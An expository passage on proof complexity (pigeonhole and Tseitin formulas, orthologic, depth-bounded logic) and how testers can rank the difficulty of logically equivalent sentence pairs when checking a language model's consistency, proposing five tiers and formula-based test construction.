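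$$(n+1) + n \cdot \frac{n(n+1)}{2}.$$

With three lockers, the formula has 12 letters and 22 clauses. With seven, it has 56 letters and 204 clauses. Computer scientists call these pigeonhole formulas, after the principle that $n+1$ pigeons can't fit into $n$ holes without sharing.

In 1985 Armin Haken proved that the shortest resolution refutation of the pigeonhole formula grows exponentially with $n$. Resolution can't express "five lockers are full" and can only list particular pupils and particular lockers. A natural refutation therefore adds the pupils one by one and tracks which set of lockers they occupy, and $n$ lockers have $2^n$ sets. Haken's theorem covers every possible resolution refutation, not just this kind.

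The theorem describes how proof length grows, so it gives little information about seven lockers. Paul Beame and Toniann Pitassi later simplified the argument and proved a minimum of $2^{n/20}$ steps for large $n$, but this formula gives less than 2 when $n$ is 7. To get an actual figure, we have to run a solver. Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, ran one called Glucose and counted its conflicts, the dead ends from which it learns new clauses by resolution. The count rose from 7 with three lockers to 7,100 with seven. Verma warns that a solver's conflict count isn't the length of the shortest proof, but it shows that the work increases steeply at sizes a tester might use.

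A proof system that can add numbers has a short proof that eight pupils can't each have their own locker when there are only seven lockers. One such system is cutting planes, where each line of a proof is an inequality. Each letter counts as 1 when true and 0 when false. Each pupil has at least one locker, so the letters add up to at least 8. But each locker has at most one pupil, so the same letters add up to at most 7, which is a contradiction.

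One gap remains, since the clauses only forbid sharing pair by pair. For three pupils and one locker, write $a$, $b$ and $c$ for the letters. The pairs give $a + b \le 1$, $a + c \le 1$ and $b + c \le 1$, which add up to

$$2a + 2b + 2c \le 3.$$

Dividing by 2 gives $a + b + c \le 1.5$, and the left side is a whole number, so it is at most 1. The same method extends the bound to more pupils, one at a time. The number of steps in the whole proof grows no faster than $n^3$.

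Arithmetic isn't even necessary. In 1976 Cook showed that resolution itself can handle the lockers if it may introduce abbreviations as it goes along. Imagine removing pupil 8 and locker 7. If another pupil had locker 7, that pupil takes over whatever pupil 8 had. A new letter records who has what afterwards:

$$q_{i,j} \text{ stands for } p_{i,j} \lor (p_{i,7} \land p_{8,j}).$$

If all eight pupils had their own lockers, the remaining seven now have their own among six lockers. After six rounds, two pupils are left with one locker, so they would have to share it, which is a contradiction. The size of the proof grows roughly as $n^4$. Samuel Buss showed in 1987 that Frege systems, which use ordinary textbook rules for "and", "or" and "not", also have polynomial-size proofs of the pigeonhole principle.

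A language model working in prose can count and define abbreviations, so the difficulty of proving this pair equivalent by resolution is no reason to excuse the model from consistency on it. Difficulty for resolution may also be a poor guide to difficulty for language models, since the models Verma tested on these and similar formulas were not consistently less accurate on the ones that were harder for the solver.

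### Odd and even numbers of lights

Another family of examples uses a different kind of counting. Suppose a building has rooms joined by corridors, and each corridor's light is on or off. A panel in each room shows whether the number of lit corridors meeting there is odd or even. Each corridor joins two rooms, so adding up the number of lit corridors at every room counts each lit corridor twice and gives an even total. The panels therefore can't all be right if an odd number of them show "odd".

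The smallest interesting building is a triangle with corridors $x$, $y$ and $z$ and three panels that all read "odd". Treat a lit corridor as 1 and work modulo 2, so that only odd and even matter. The panels become

$$x + y = 1, \qquad y + z = 1, \qquad x + z = 1.$$

Each letter appears twice, so adding the equations gives $0 = 1$. This is Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations. For a building of 40 rooms with an odd number of "odd" panels, 39 additions are enough. As with the lockers, we can turn this into a test pair, since "the first 39 panels are right" is equivalent to "the first 39 panels are right and the last one is wrong".

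The corresponding sets of clauses are called Tseitin formulas, after Grigori Tseitin. If three corridors meet in every room, each panel rules out four settings of its lights and needs one clause for each. Forty such rooms have 60 corridors and need 160 clauses.

Resolution can simulate the additions, but the results have to be written as clauses. An equation that says whether the sum of $k$ letters is odd or even takes $2^{k-1}$ clauses. When we add up the equations for a group of rooms, the letters for corridors inside the group cancel, leaving only the letters for corridors that lead out of it. So the number of clauses needed depends on the layout of the building.

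Suppose the rooms form a ladder, two long rows with a cross-corridor at each rung. If we work from one end to the other, the rooms we have covered never have more than three corridors leading out, so no equation needs more than four clauses and the refutation stays short. But in an expander, a graph where every group of up to half the rooms has many corridors leading out in proportion to its size, we get large equations whatever order we cover the rooms in. An equation with 20 letters needs 524,288 clauses. Alasdair Urquhart proved in 1987 that every resolution refutation of suitable formulas on expanders has exponential length, so a cleverer order doesn't help.

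Verma compared the two layouts on the solver Glucose, using nearly the same number of clauses per letter. At around 60 letters, the median conflict count was 5,550 for the well-connected buildings and 117 for the ladders. The ratio between the two layouts' conflict counts, averaged over the formulas of each size, grew from 3.3 at the smallest size to 51.4 at the largest. The well-connected buildings were also harder for five other solvers at the larger sizes. The two layouts would be almost equally hard for Gaussian elimination.

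| Equivalence | Resolution | A method suited to it |
|---|---|---|
| $n+1$ pupils, $n$ lockers | exponential in $n$ | adding inequalities, about $n^3$ steps |
| Panels in a well-connected building | exponential in the number of rooms | adding equations, one fewer than the number of rooms |
| Panels in a ladder | polynomial | adding equations, one fewer than the number of rooms |

How hard an equivalence is to prove depends on the proof method. A tester who reports that a pair "needs thousands of steps" has to name the proof system, and should check whether the model might be using one that needs fewer.

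### Proofs that exist and proofs that one can find

Even if a pair has a short proof in the chosen system, the model still has to find it. Aaronson traces the question of how hard this is to a 1956 letter from the logician Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann. Gödel asked how long it would take to decide whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most $n$ symbols. A computer could try all the roughly $2^n$ strings, but for $n = 1000$ the universe would have decayed into black holes and radiation before it finished. Gödel saw no obvious way to rule out a method needing only something like $n$ or $n^2$ steps, and he saw that such a method would let machines take over most of mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions. If we allow any polynomial number of steps, his question becomes P versus NP.

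In proof complexity, a proof system is automatable if some algorithm, given any unsatisfiable formula, finds a refutation in time polynomial in the length of the formula and of its shortest refutation. The algorithm therefore gets more time on formulas whose refutations are all long. In 2019 Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller proved that resolution is not automatable unless P = NP. They showed that it is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, even to distinguish formulas with polynomial-length refutations from formulas whose refutations are all far longer than any polynomial.

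So testers can't expect a program to find the length of the shortest resolution proof for every pair. If they have a 40-step proof, they know the shortest has at most 40 steps. If a search finds no proof, they learn very little, because it may have missed a short one. Finding a 40-step proof can also take more than 40 steps of work, so a fair budget has to leave room for false starts, unless the model is given the proof and only has to check it.

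Worst-case hardness describes how the work grows over an infinite class of problems, and a particular problem in the class may be trivial. The formulas in Verma's experiments varied widely in difficulty. Besides the two kinds of building, Verma ran random unsatisfiable formulas with more than twice as many clauses per letter. All three sets had about 60 letters, but the median number of conflicts was 43.5 for the random formulas, 117 for the ladders and 5,550 for the well-connected buildings. All of these are instances of a coNP-complete problem, and so is the example of the rain and the ground, so that label doesn't show how hard a particular test pair is to prove.

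Solving P versus NP would not remove the gap between the difficulty of a class of problems and the difficulty of its individual members. Lance Fortnow points out in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that an algorithm could show that P equals NP but be too slow to use, or P could differ from NP while SAT solvers and neural networks still did well on the problems people care about.

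Proof length can measure how hard a single equivalence is to prove, but only if the tester fixes the proof system in advance. Under the Cook–Reckhow definition, someone could add any single equivalence to the rules as an axiom, and its proof would then be one line long. Testers who chose the rules after seeing a model's answers could make any equivalence it failed on look as easy or as hard to prove as they liked.

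### What changed in October 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI independently refuted the exponential time hypothesis, with algorithms that solve 3-SAT in time $2^{o(n)}$. Anthropic's model found the core of the company's algorithm on 16 October, with no human input, while producing 14 million tokens (the units in which language models write text). Anthropic also formalised the result in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

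Simpler arguments followed quickly. Fortnow, on the blog Computational Complexity, recommends starting with one by Ryan O'Donnell, who aimed for simplicity over speed. An even simpler refutation appeared a month after the first announcements, and John D. Cook reported on it in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

Both companies' new algorithms count the rows that satisfy a formula, so they can also check equivalence by counting the rows in which two formulas disagree. If the count is zero, the formulas are equivalent. To use the algorithms on arbitrary formulas, we first have to introduce new letters for the parts, as we did for the island, and these letters count towards $n$. The algorithms can therefore check equivalence in time $2^{o(L)}$, where $L$ is the combined length of the two formulas. For two rule books that set long conditions on 60 choices, $L$ would be much larger than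 60, but still far below the size at which, by Szeider's calculation, OpenAI's algorithm improves on exhaustive search.

Many other claims of hardness had rested on the hypothesis, or on a stronger version that was disproved along with it. For example, the hypothesis implied that finding a large clique, a group of points that are all linked to one another, in a network of $n$ points takes exponential time. Fortnow notes that these claims haven't been disproved, but they have lost their support.

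Bill Gasarch suggests a weaker replacement in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026): for some $c$ between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time $2^{n^c}$. This may be useful to theorists, but it doesn't help estimate how much computation a test pair requires. With $c = 1/2$ and $n = 60$, the expression is only about 215, which is a trivial amount of computation. Gasarch also lists two other popular assumptions, about how fast much easier problems can be solved, that AI-discovered algorithms overturned in the same month. A standard that excused models based on such assumptions would need rewriting each time one was disproved.

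Haken's and Urquhart's theorems still hold, because neither depends on the hypothesis. They concern only resolution refutations, so a fast algorithm that works in some other way doesn't contradict them. When one of the new algorithms finds no satisfying row, the complete record of its run counts as a proof in the Cook–Reckhow sense, and its length is $2^{o(n)}$ for every unsatisfiable 3-SAT formula. Resolution needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps, for some $c > 0$, on the formulas for well-connected buildings with $n$ corridors. So for large enough $n$, the algorithms must be doing something that resolution can't simulate efficiently.

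The theorem of Atserias and Müller also still holds, since it depends on P differing from NP. They also showed that automating resolution in subexponential time would give subexponential algorithms for all of NP. Fortnow explains that such algorithms would require solving 3-SAT in time $2^{n^{o(1)}}$, and that OpenAI's result is far from that.

### What nobody can yet prove

Nobody knows how to show that an equivalence has no short proof in a strong proof system, one that can count and define abbreviations as a language model can. Such a system would otherwise be a convenient way to measure how hard an equivalence is to prove. More equivalences would have short proofs in it, and a model's failure on a pair without one would be easier to excuse.

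Go Check Yourself's *Complexity theory and proof complexity* (2026), a page that tracks open problems, lists what had been proved as of 5 December. Mathematicians have proved exponential lower bounds on proof length for resolution, for polynomial calculus (which reasons with polynomial equations), and for Frege systems with a fixed limit on how deeply "and" and "or" may alternate. The pigeonhole formulas are hard for these restricted Frege systems as well. But if the restricted systems may also count modulo a prime number, no one has proved that any family of tautologies needs proofs of more than polynomial length. The same is true of unrestricted Frege systems and of extended Frege, which adds abbreviations.

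Whether NP equals coNP is also an open question. A proof that they differ would also prove P ≠ NP, because swapping the "yes" and "no" answers to a problem in P gives another problem in P, so if P equalled NP, coNP would equal NP too. On 3 December, Fortnow called P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics and said he doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine".

Scott Aaronson is more hopeful. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that concerns how many additions and multiplications certain calculations need. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson raised his confidence in P ≠ NP to 96%, after lowering it from 97% to 95% when the exponential time hypothesis was disproved. A day later, after OpenAI had also proved lower bounds for matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform,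 he wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he felt for the first time that a proof was "not far". The pace of results in 2026 makes his view hard to dismiss. But even a proof of P ≠ NP wouldn't settle whether NP equals coNP, so it wouldn't show that some tautologies lack short proofs.

A tester has firmer grounds for faulting a model's inconsistency than for excusing it. A single written proof sets an upper limit on the length of proof an equivalence needs. But for a model that can use textbook logic, no known theorem shows that any family of equivalences needs proofs of more than polynomial length. A tester who marks a pair as too hard to prove can therefore say only that nobody has found a short proof, and should be ready to change the mark if someone does.

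## Sorting equivalences by the fastest method that decides them

Testers can't count on a program to find the shortest proof that two formulas are equivalent, but they can run decision procedures with known time limits and see which ones accept the pair. A decision procedure is a program that answers yes or no on every input. Most of the fast ones use only some of the laws of logic. A yes from one of these proves that the formulas are equivalent and gives an upper limit on the work needed to find out, while a no means only that those laws aren't enough to prove it.

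### Reordering and renaming

The fastest method classifies two formulas as equivalent if they differ only in the order of the parts joined by "and" or "or". It treats each formula as a tree with letters at the tips and compares the trees, ignoring the order of the branches. A textbook algorithm by Alfred Aho, John Hopcroft and Jeffrey Ullman does this in little more time than it takes to read the formulas.

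If a tester renames "ferry" to "barge", the new statement is about something else, so the two statements aren't equivalent by truth table. But whether a conclusion follows from its premises doesn't change if the same renaming is applied throughout both. The tester knows which words were swapped, so a program can swap them back before comparing.

### A normal form, worked through

Verification software may take a very long time to confirm that a large formula is equivalent to a copy with a few parts reordered. *Equivalence Checking for Orthocomplemented Bisemilattices in Log-Linear Time* (Guilloud and Kunčak, 2022) builds on the tree algorithm to fix this. Its procedure can reorder and regroup parts, drop repeats, cancel double negations, simplify with "true" and "false", and replace "x or not x" with "true". It also applies De Morgan's laws, by which "not (x and y)" is equivalent to "not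 x or not y", and "not (x or y)" to "not x and not y". Mathematicians call a structure that obeys all these laws an orthocomplemented bisemilattice. For formulas of total length $n$, the running time grows no faster than $n (\log n)^2$.

The procedure computes a normal form, a standard version of each formula, such that two formulas are equivalent under the laws exactly when their normal forms match. Take the island again, where $A$ is "the bridge is closed", $B$ is "the ferry is open" and $C$ is "the tunnel is open". The first statement is "the bridge is closed, and the ferry or the tunnel is open". The second is "it is not true that either the tunnel and the ferry are both shut or the bridge is open". In symbols, the pair is

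$$A \land (B \lor C) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \neg\big((\neg C \land \neg B) \lor \neg A\big).$$

First, the procedure removes every "and", using the fact that $x \land y$ is equivalent to $\neg(\neg x \lor \neg y)$, and cancels double negations. This gives

$$\neg\big(\neg A \lor \neg(B \lor C)\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \neg\big(\neg(C \lor B) \lor \neg A\big).$$

It then works upwards from the letters, giving each part a code number. It reserves 0 for "false" and 1 for "true", so $A$, $B$ and $C$ get 2, 3 and 4. To code a larger part, it writes down the connective and the sorted codes of its pieces. If an earlier part had the same description, the new part gets that part's code. Otherwise it gets the next free number.

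| Part of the first formula | Part of the second | Description after sorting | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| $B \lor C$ | $C \lor B$ | or, 3, 4 | 5 |
| $\neg A$ | $\neg A$ | not, 2 | 6 |
| $\neg(B \lor C)$ | $\neg(C \lor B)$ | not, 5 | 7 |
| $\neg A \lor \neg(B \lor C)$ | $\neg(C \lor B) \lor \neg A$ | or, 6, 7 | 8 |
| the whole formula | the whole formula | not, 8 | 9 |

Both formulas end up with code 9, so the procedure accepts the pair. At each "or", it also checks for three simplifications, none of which apply to this pair. It would merge any "or" nested directly inside, delete repeated codes and zeros, and replace the whole "or" with "true" if it contained a 1, or both a piece and its negation.

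Contraposition is just as easy to check. Logicians read "if $A$ then $B$" as $\neg A \lor B$, so the contrapositive, "if not $B$ then not $A$", becomes $\neg\neg B \lor \neg A$. Cancelling the double negation and sorting the disjuncts makes the two formulas identical.

The procedure rejects absorption, the law that $A \land (A \lor B)$ is equivalent to $A$. It rewrites $A \land (A \lor B)$ as $\neg(\neg A \lor \neg(A \lor B))$ and can't simplify further, because neither disjunction contains two disjuncts that are identical or negations of each other.

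### Why orthologic rejects distribution

Adding absorption to those laws gives orthologic. Researchers first studied logics of this kind to describe experiments in quantum mechanics, where the distributive law fails. Orthologic is useful in computing because a program can decide equivalence in quadratic time, using the proof search in *Orthologic with Axioms* (Guilloud and Kunčak, 2024).

Each line of an orthologic proof contains at most two formulas. To show that $X$ implies $Y$, the search breaks one of them into parts. If $X$ is an "and", the search keeps one half and discards the other. If $X$ is an "or", each half must imply $Y$. If $Y$ is an "and", $X$ must imply both halves, and if $Y$ is an "or", the search picks one half and tries to show that $X$ implies it. A problem with $n$ subformulas has at most about $4n^2$ possible lines, so a program that stores its results does at most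 that many small tasks.

The equivalence of $A \land (A \lor B)$ and $A$, known as absorption, follows immediately. The conjunction implies $A$ because $A$ is its first conjunct. Conversely, $A$ implies both conjuncts, since it implies itself and is the left disjunct of $A \lor B$.

For distribution, we need to show that $A \land (B \lor C)$ implies $(A \land B) \lor (A \land C)$. There are four ways to start:

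- Keep $A$. It doesn't imply the right side, because the ferry and the tunnel might both be shut.
- Keep $B \lor C$. That doesn't either, because the bridge might be open.
- Aim for $A \land B$, which fails if only the tunnel is open.
- Aim for $A \land C$, which fails if only the ferry is open.

The search may also drop one side, but then it would have to show that the left side is never true or that the right side always is. Every option requires proving something false, so orthologic has no proof. A person would keep $A$ in mind while considering $B$ and $C$ in turn, which takes three formulas at once. Orthologic is fast because it handles at most two formulas at a time, but this limit also prevents it from proving the distributive law.

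The same limit affects a more basic inference. From "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the ground is wet", it follows that the ground is wet. If we join the two premises into one formula, orthologic can't reach the conclusion, because it has to discard one of them. Guilloud and Kunčak avoid this by letting premises enter as separate axioms, which the search can use any number of times. This raises the time from quadratic to at most cubic. So whether orthologic accepts an inference can depend on how the tester writes it down.

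Theorems about resolution imply limits on orthologic, even with axioms. Guilloud and Kunčak show that resolution can simulate any proof in orthologic with axioms using clauses of at most five literals. The number of such clauses is polynomial in the number of letters, so the simulation needs at most polynomially many steps. But Haken proved that resolution needs exponentially many steps for the lockers, and Urquhart proved the same for well-connected buildings. Orthologic with axioms therefore fails on both once they are large enough.

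Testers can use a version of the procedure that Guilloud and Pit-Claudel (2025) proved correct in Coq, software that checks proofs, in *Verified and Optimized Implementation of Orthologic Proof Search*. In doing so, they found a missing case in an earlier published proof. They also built a complete solver that alternates between simplifying with orthologic and trying a letter as true and then as false. For distribution, trying $A$ is enough, because both formulas reduce to $B \lor C$ if $A$ is true and both are false if $A$ is false.

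### Counting nested suppositions

Cherniak complained that philosophers lacked a theory of how difficult different inferences are. *Depth-Bounded Logic for Realistic Agents* (D'Agostino, 2013) responds to this complaint. It observes that anyone who understands "if … then" can infer $B$ from "if $A$ then $B$" and $A$, while fewer people can follow a complicated argument by cases. It proposes measuring difficulty by inference depth, the number of nested case splits ("suppose it is true, suppose it is false") that an inference needs.

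Depth 0 allows no suppositions. Its rules pass information between a statement and its immediate parts. For example, if "$A$ or $B$" is true and $A$ is false, then $B$ is true, and if $A$ is true, then "$A$ or $B$" is true. D’Agostino (2015), in *An Informational View of Classical Logic*, borrows an example from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine to show that what we know about the parts of an "or" statement doesn't always fix what we know about the whole. Someone may know that an animal is a mouse or a chipmunk without knowing which. Likewise, at depth 0 an "or" statement can count as true while both its parts remain undecided.

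Some valid inferences have a depth greater than 0. In an example from D'Agostino, we know "$A$ or $B$" and "not-$A$ or $B$", so $B$ must be true, but no rule applies. If we suppose that $A$ is true, the second statement gives $B$. If we suppose that it is false, the first does. The inference therefore has depth 1. In general, a conclusion has depth at most $k+1$ if, for some statement $S$, it follows at depth $k$ both when we add "$S$ is true" to what we know and when we add "$S$ is false". If one supposition leads to a contradiction, the conclusion only has to follow from the other.

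*Semantics and proof-theory of depth bounded Boolean logics* (D’Agostino, Finger and Gabbay, 2013) shows that if $S$ must be a part of the premises or the conclusion, a program can decide whether an inference of size $n$ has depth at most $k$ in time proportional to $n^{k+2}$. Ignoring constant factors, a program needs ten thousand steps to check an inference with 100 symbols at depth 0, a million at depth 1 and a hundred million at depth 2.

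A pair such as absorption or distribution has two directions, and its depth is the depth of the harder one.

- $A \land (A \lor B)$ and $A$: depth 0. From the first we read off $A$. From $A$ we get $A \lor B$, and then we join the two.
- $A \lor (A \land B)$ and $A$: depth 1. This is the other form of absorption. Getting from $A$ to the longer formula takes one rule, but the longer formula doesn't say which half is true. Suppose $A$ is false. Then $A \land B$ must be true, which makes $A$ true, a contradiction.
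- Distribution: depth 1. Given $A$ and $B \lor C$, suppose that $B$ is true, and we have $A \land B$. Suppose it is false, and we have $C$ and so $A \land C$. Going back, suppose that $A \land B$ is true, and we can read off both $A$ and $B$. Suppose it is false, and $A \land C$ must be true, which gives $A$ and $C$.

The last of these splits was on a compound statement, $A \land B$. If we can make suppositions only about single letters, the reverse direction needs two nested splits, because supposing that $B$ is true doesn't establish $A$, and supposing that $A$ is true doesn't settle which of $B$ and $C$ holds. So distribution has depth 1 or 2, depending on whether the tester lets the reasoner make suppositions about compound statements.

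Some trivial changes also count as harder than others when we measure by depth. Swapping the halves of "$A$ and $B$" has depth 0, because we know both halves are true and can join them in either order. Swapping the halves of "$A$ or $B$" has depth 1, because we don't know which half is true. These depths are reversed if we start from the statement being false, because we then know that both halves of "$A$ or $B$" are false but not which half of "$A$ and $B$" is. A tester who uses depth has to consider both starting points, because a model may answer no to the first question in a test pair.

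Complexity classes describe whole families of questions, but depth, as D'Agostino points out, is a property of a single proof, so it applies to a single inference. This is an advantage, but it requires strict rules about suppositions. D'Agostino and colleagues also study a stronger version in which the reasoner can keep each result and start the next supposition afresh, so ten case splits made one after another still count as depth 1. This version takes time proportional to $n^{2k+2}$. If the reasoner may also suppose any statement, even one that doesn't occur in the problem, every valid inference in propositional logic has depth 1, because the reasoner can establish each axiom of a textbook system with one split and derive everything else from the axioms at depth 0.

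Gerhard Lakemeyer, Hector Levesque and others developed a similar idea in logics of limited belief. An agent at level 0 believes what it can derive from its information in simple steps, and each further level allows one more case split. In 2018 Yijia Chen, Abdallah Saffidine and Christoph Schwering proved that reasoning without quantifiers in such a logic takes polynomial time at any fixed level, but is PSPACE-complete when the level is part of the input. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. It includes NP and coNP, and most researchers expect its hardest problems to be harder than deciding equivalence.

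A game shows where the extra difficulty comes from. In each of $k$ rounds, one player picks a statement to split on, based on the opponent's earlier answers, and the opponent decides whether it is true. Deciding whether the first player can always win is a typical PSPACE problem. A tester should therefore check only whether a pair has depth at most 1 or 2, which a program can do, instead of trying to find the exact depth of every pair.

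### Restricted kinds of clause

Some formulas are easy to compare because of the kind of statement they contain. Three kinds matter most to a tester:

- 2-clauses, which have two literals each. We can read "$x$ or $y$" as "if not $x$, then $y$", and a program only has to follow the arrows from one literal to the next.
- Horn clauses, which have at most one literal without a negation. They include rules of the form "if $a$ and $b$ and $c$, then $d$". The program starts with the known facts, applies every rule whose conditions they meet, and repeats until nothing new appears.
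- Linear equations that say whether a sum is odd or even, like those for the panels of lights. The program adds equations to eliminate letters.

These methods decide satisfiability, but they can also be used to decide equivalence. Let $F$ and $G$ be two sets of 2-clauses. They are equivalent if $F$ implies every clause in $G$ and $G$ implies every clause in $F$. To check whether $F$ implies "$x$ or $y$", we add "not $x$" and "not $y$" to $F$ and test whether the result is unsatisfiable. Each addition is a single literal, so the fast method still works. The same is true of Horn clauses. To check whether a set of equations implies another equation, we add the negation of that equation, which is also an equation.

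In 2002 Elmar Böhler, Edith Hemaspaandra, Steffen Reith and Heribert Vollmer proved how hard it is to decide equivalence between formulas that join constraints with "and", when the constraints come from a fixed set of types. The problem takes polynomial time if the whole set is of one of the three kinds above, or of a fourth that mirrors Horn clauses by allowing at most one negated literal. For every other set it is coNP-complete, even for some sets that make satisfiability trivial. For example, if every clause contains an unnegated letter, making all the letters true satisfies the formula, but comparing two such formulas can be as hard as comparing any two.

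Guilloud and Kunčak prove that orthologic with axioms solves every problem made only of 2-clauses or only of Horn clauses. This includes the triangle, the smallest set of panels, where each equation involves two letters and becomes a pair of 2-clauses. The proof does not cover panels where three corridors meet.

### Methods that settle everything

Given enough time, binary decision diagrams and SAT solvers can decide any equivalence in propositional logic. A binary decision diagram is a flow chart that checks the letters in a fixed order and merges any parts that would continue in the same way. Two formulas are equivalent exactly when they have the same diagram under the same order. Both statements about the island in the distributive law give the same chart, which first checks whether the bridge is closed. If it isn't, the result is "false". If it is, the chart checks the ferry, and checks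 the tunnel only if the ferry is shut.

The diagram can become enormous, and its size may depend on the order of the questions. For example, take 20 pairs of letters and the formula "$a_1$ and $b_1$, or $a_2$ and $b_2$, or …". If each question about an $a$ is followed by the one about its partner $b$, the diagram needs 40 questions. If all the $a$'s come first, it needs a separate branch for every combination of their values, and about two million questions in total. SAT solvers avoid constructing the whole diagram, but they may still take exponential time, as resolution-based solvers must on the largest problems about lockers and buildings.

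First-order logic adds "every" and "some" to propositional logic. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide equivalence for every pair of first-order statements. A program that lists all possible proofs will eventually find one if two statements are equivalent, but it may run forever if they aren't. Some pairs are still easy to decide. For example, "all birds can fly" and "anything that cannot fly is not a bird" differ by a single contraposition.

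### Where the measures disagree

The table compares these measures on eight pairs. In the chain pair, the first statement consists of the fact $p_0$ and 20 rules, from "if $p_0$ then $p_1$" to "if $p_{19}$ then $p_{20}$", and the second statement adds $p_{20}$. The panels belong to a well-connected building with 40 rooms, and eight pupils have to share the seven lockers. The orthologic column treats each statement as one formula. The two depth columns start from the information that one statement is true or that it is false, and allow suppositions about any part of the pair.

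| Pair | Bisemilattice laws | Orthologic | Depth from true | Depth from false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A \land B$ and $B \land A$ | accept | accepts | 0 | 1 |
| $A \to B$ and $\neg B \to \neg A$ | accept | accepts | 1 | 0 |
| $\neg(A \land B)$ and $\neg A \lor \neg B$ | accept | accepts | 1 | 0 |
| $A \land (A \lor B)$ and $A$ | reject | accepts | 0 | 1 |
| Distribution | reject | rejects | 1 | 1 |
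| Chain of 20 rules | reject | rejects | 0 | 1 |
| Panels, 40 rooms | reject | rejects | grows with the rooms | grows with the rooms |
| Eight pupils, seven lockers | reject | rejects | grows with the lockers | grows with the lockers |

The "grows" entries follow from the results on resolution. A proof of depth $k$ has at most $2^k$ branches, and resolution can simulate each branch in a small number of steps. So if the shortest resolution proof is exponentially long, $k$ must grow roughly in proportion to the problem's size. Small cases can still have shallow proofs. For example, three pupils and two lockers need only one supposition, because placing one pupil determines where the others would have to go.

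Textbooks treat distribution as a single step, but it can't be proved in orthologic, and neither can the lockers example. The chain takes 20 steps, but it is shallower than contraposition if we count from "true". The panels example can't be proved in orthologic either and needs many nested suppositions, but it can be decided with 39 additions.

Declaring one procedure in advance and using it for every equivalence is simple and prevents adjustments after the results are in, but whichever procedure the tester chose, some failures that look like plain mistakes would be excused. For example, a tester who used only orthologic would excuse a model that answered yes to "the bridge is closed, and the ferry or the tunnel is open" and no to "the bridge is closed and the ferry is open, or the bridge is closed and the tunnel is open."

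A more cautious tester could call a pair easy only if every method on a list decides it quickly. This would keep the model from being faulted because of one peculiar method, but it would excuse far too much, since one slow method would be enough to make a pair count as hard. Adding a weak method to the list would make more pairs count as hard, even though the pairs hadn't changed.

The best choice is to sort each pair by the fastest of several methods, because one quick method is enough to settle a pair quickly, even if the others fail. Not knowing in advance which method will work matters little, since a program that runs six methods side by side takes at most about six times as long as the fastest of them. The list of methods has to be short and fixed before testing, because a long enough list of special tricks would make every pair look easy. It should also include methods that a model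 can use when reasoning in prose, such as counting.

### Five tiers

The tiers below apply this rule. A pair belongs to the first tier whose test it passes. The cut-offs are a proposal, and another tester might reasonably allow depth 3 or leave out counting.

For tier 2, the tester publishes a list of laws, which would include contraposition, De Morgan's laws and absorption. The list must also include distribution, because an orthologic test would miss it. A program can try each law at each place in one formula and check whether the result matches the other formula after reordering. A pair that takes hundreds of these steps goes into tier 3 even if it passes an orthologic test, because small failure rates on single steps add up over a long chain.

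The counting routine in tier 3 converts "no two pupils share this locker" to "this locker has at most one pupil" and then adds up the totals. Without this routine, the locker example would belong in tier 4. Tier 3 also includes any pair with at most five sentence letters, because its truth table has at most 32 rows.

A tester can know that a tier 5 pair is equivalent even if no program on the list can find a proof. Someone who builds the pair by applying thousands of small changes, each of which preserves equivalence, already has a proof. The school's two rule books belong in tier 4 if a solver can show within the time limit that they agree, and otherwise in tier 5.

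The tiers sort pairs only by method, so the tester should also record how many steps the method took. A chain of 20 rules and a chain of 20,000 are both in tier 3, but a limit on computation might allow only the first.

| Tier | Test for admission | Time | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Surface rewrites | The formulas match after reordering, and after undoing any renaming | little more than reading them | $A \land B$ and $B \land A$ |
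| 2. One-step laws | One use of a law on the published list, apart from reordering | polynomial | contraposition, De Morgan, absorption, distribution |
| 3. Quick procedures | One of these succeeds: orthologic, with or without axioms; depth at most 2; the methods for 2-clauses, Horn clauses or linear equations; counting; a truth table of at most 32 rows | polynomial | the chain of 20 rules, the panels, the lockers |
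| 4. Search | A decision diagram or SAT solver settles the pair within a stated time limit | exponential at worst | the two rule books, if a solver finishes |
| 5. Beyond the listed methods | The tester has a proof, but no listed method finds one within the limit | no useful bound | the rule books if no solver finishes, difficult first-order pairs |

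## Writing test pairs that really are equivalent

A tier describes a pair of formulas, but a language model is given sentences. If the sentences don't mean what the formulas mean, the model may be right to answer them differently. Such mismatches are common when testers reword questions freely. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 560,000 tests that rewrote a text and compared the answers. They inspected 967 of the apparent failures by hand and found that only 62% were real faults. The false alarms came most often from the rewriting. In one, a routine for adding spelling mistakes turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?"

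### From a formula to two questions

A tester can avoid much of this by rewriting the formula instead of the sentence. In October 2026 Zhou and colleagues released LGMT, a tool that automates the method of their earlier study. Each test case has premises and a conclusion, and the model must classify the conclusion as true, false or unknown given the premises. In one case, the premises include that all citizens of Lawton Park, a neighbourhood in Seattle, use the zip code 98199, and that Tom is a citizen of Lawton Park. The right answer for the conclusion that Tom is a citizen of Washington is "unknown", because the premises don't include the fact that Seattle is in Washington.

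Turning this case into a test pair takes seven steps:

1. Start from a formula. Write $R(x)$ for "$x$ is a citizen of Lawton Park", $Z(x)$ for "$x$ uses 98199" and $\forall x$ for "for every $x$". The premise about zip codes is $\forall x\,(R(x) \to Z(x))$.
2. Rewrite it by a known law. "If $R$ then $Z$" is equivalent to "not $R$, or $Z$", which gives $\forall x\,(\neg R(x) \lor Z(x))$. LGMT has 20 built-in rules, which change a formula, rename its symbols, rearrange the premises or restate the conclusion.
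3. Have a solver confirm the equivalence. LGMT uses Z3, a program that handles many first-order formulas as well as propositional ones.
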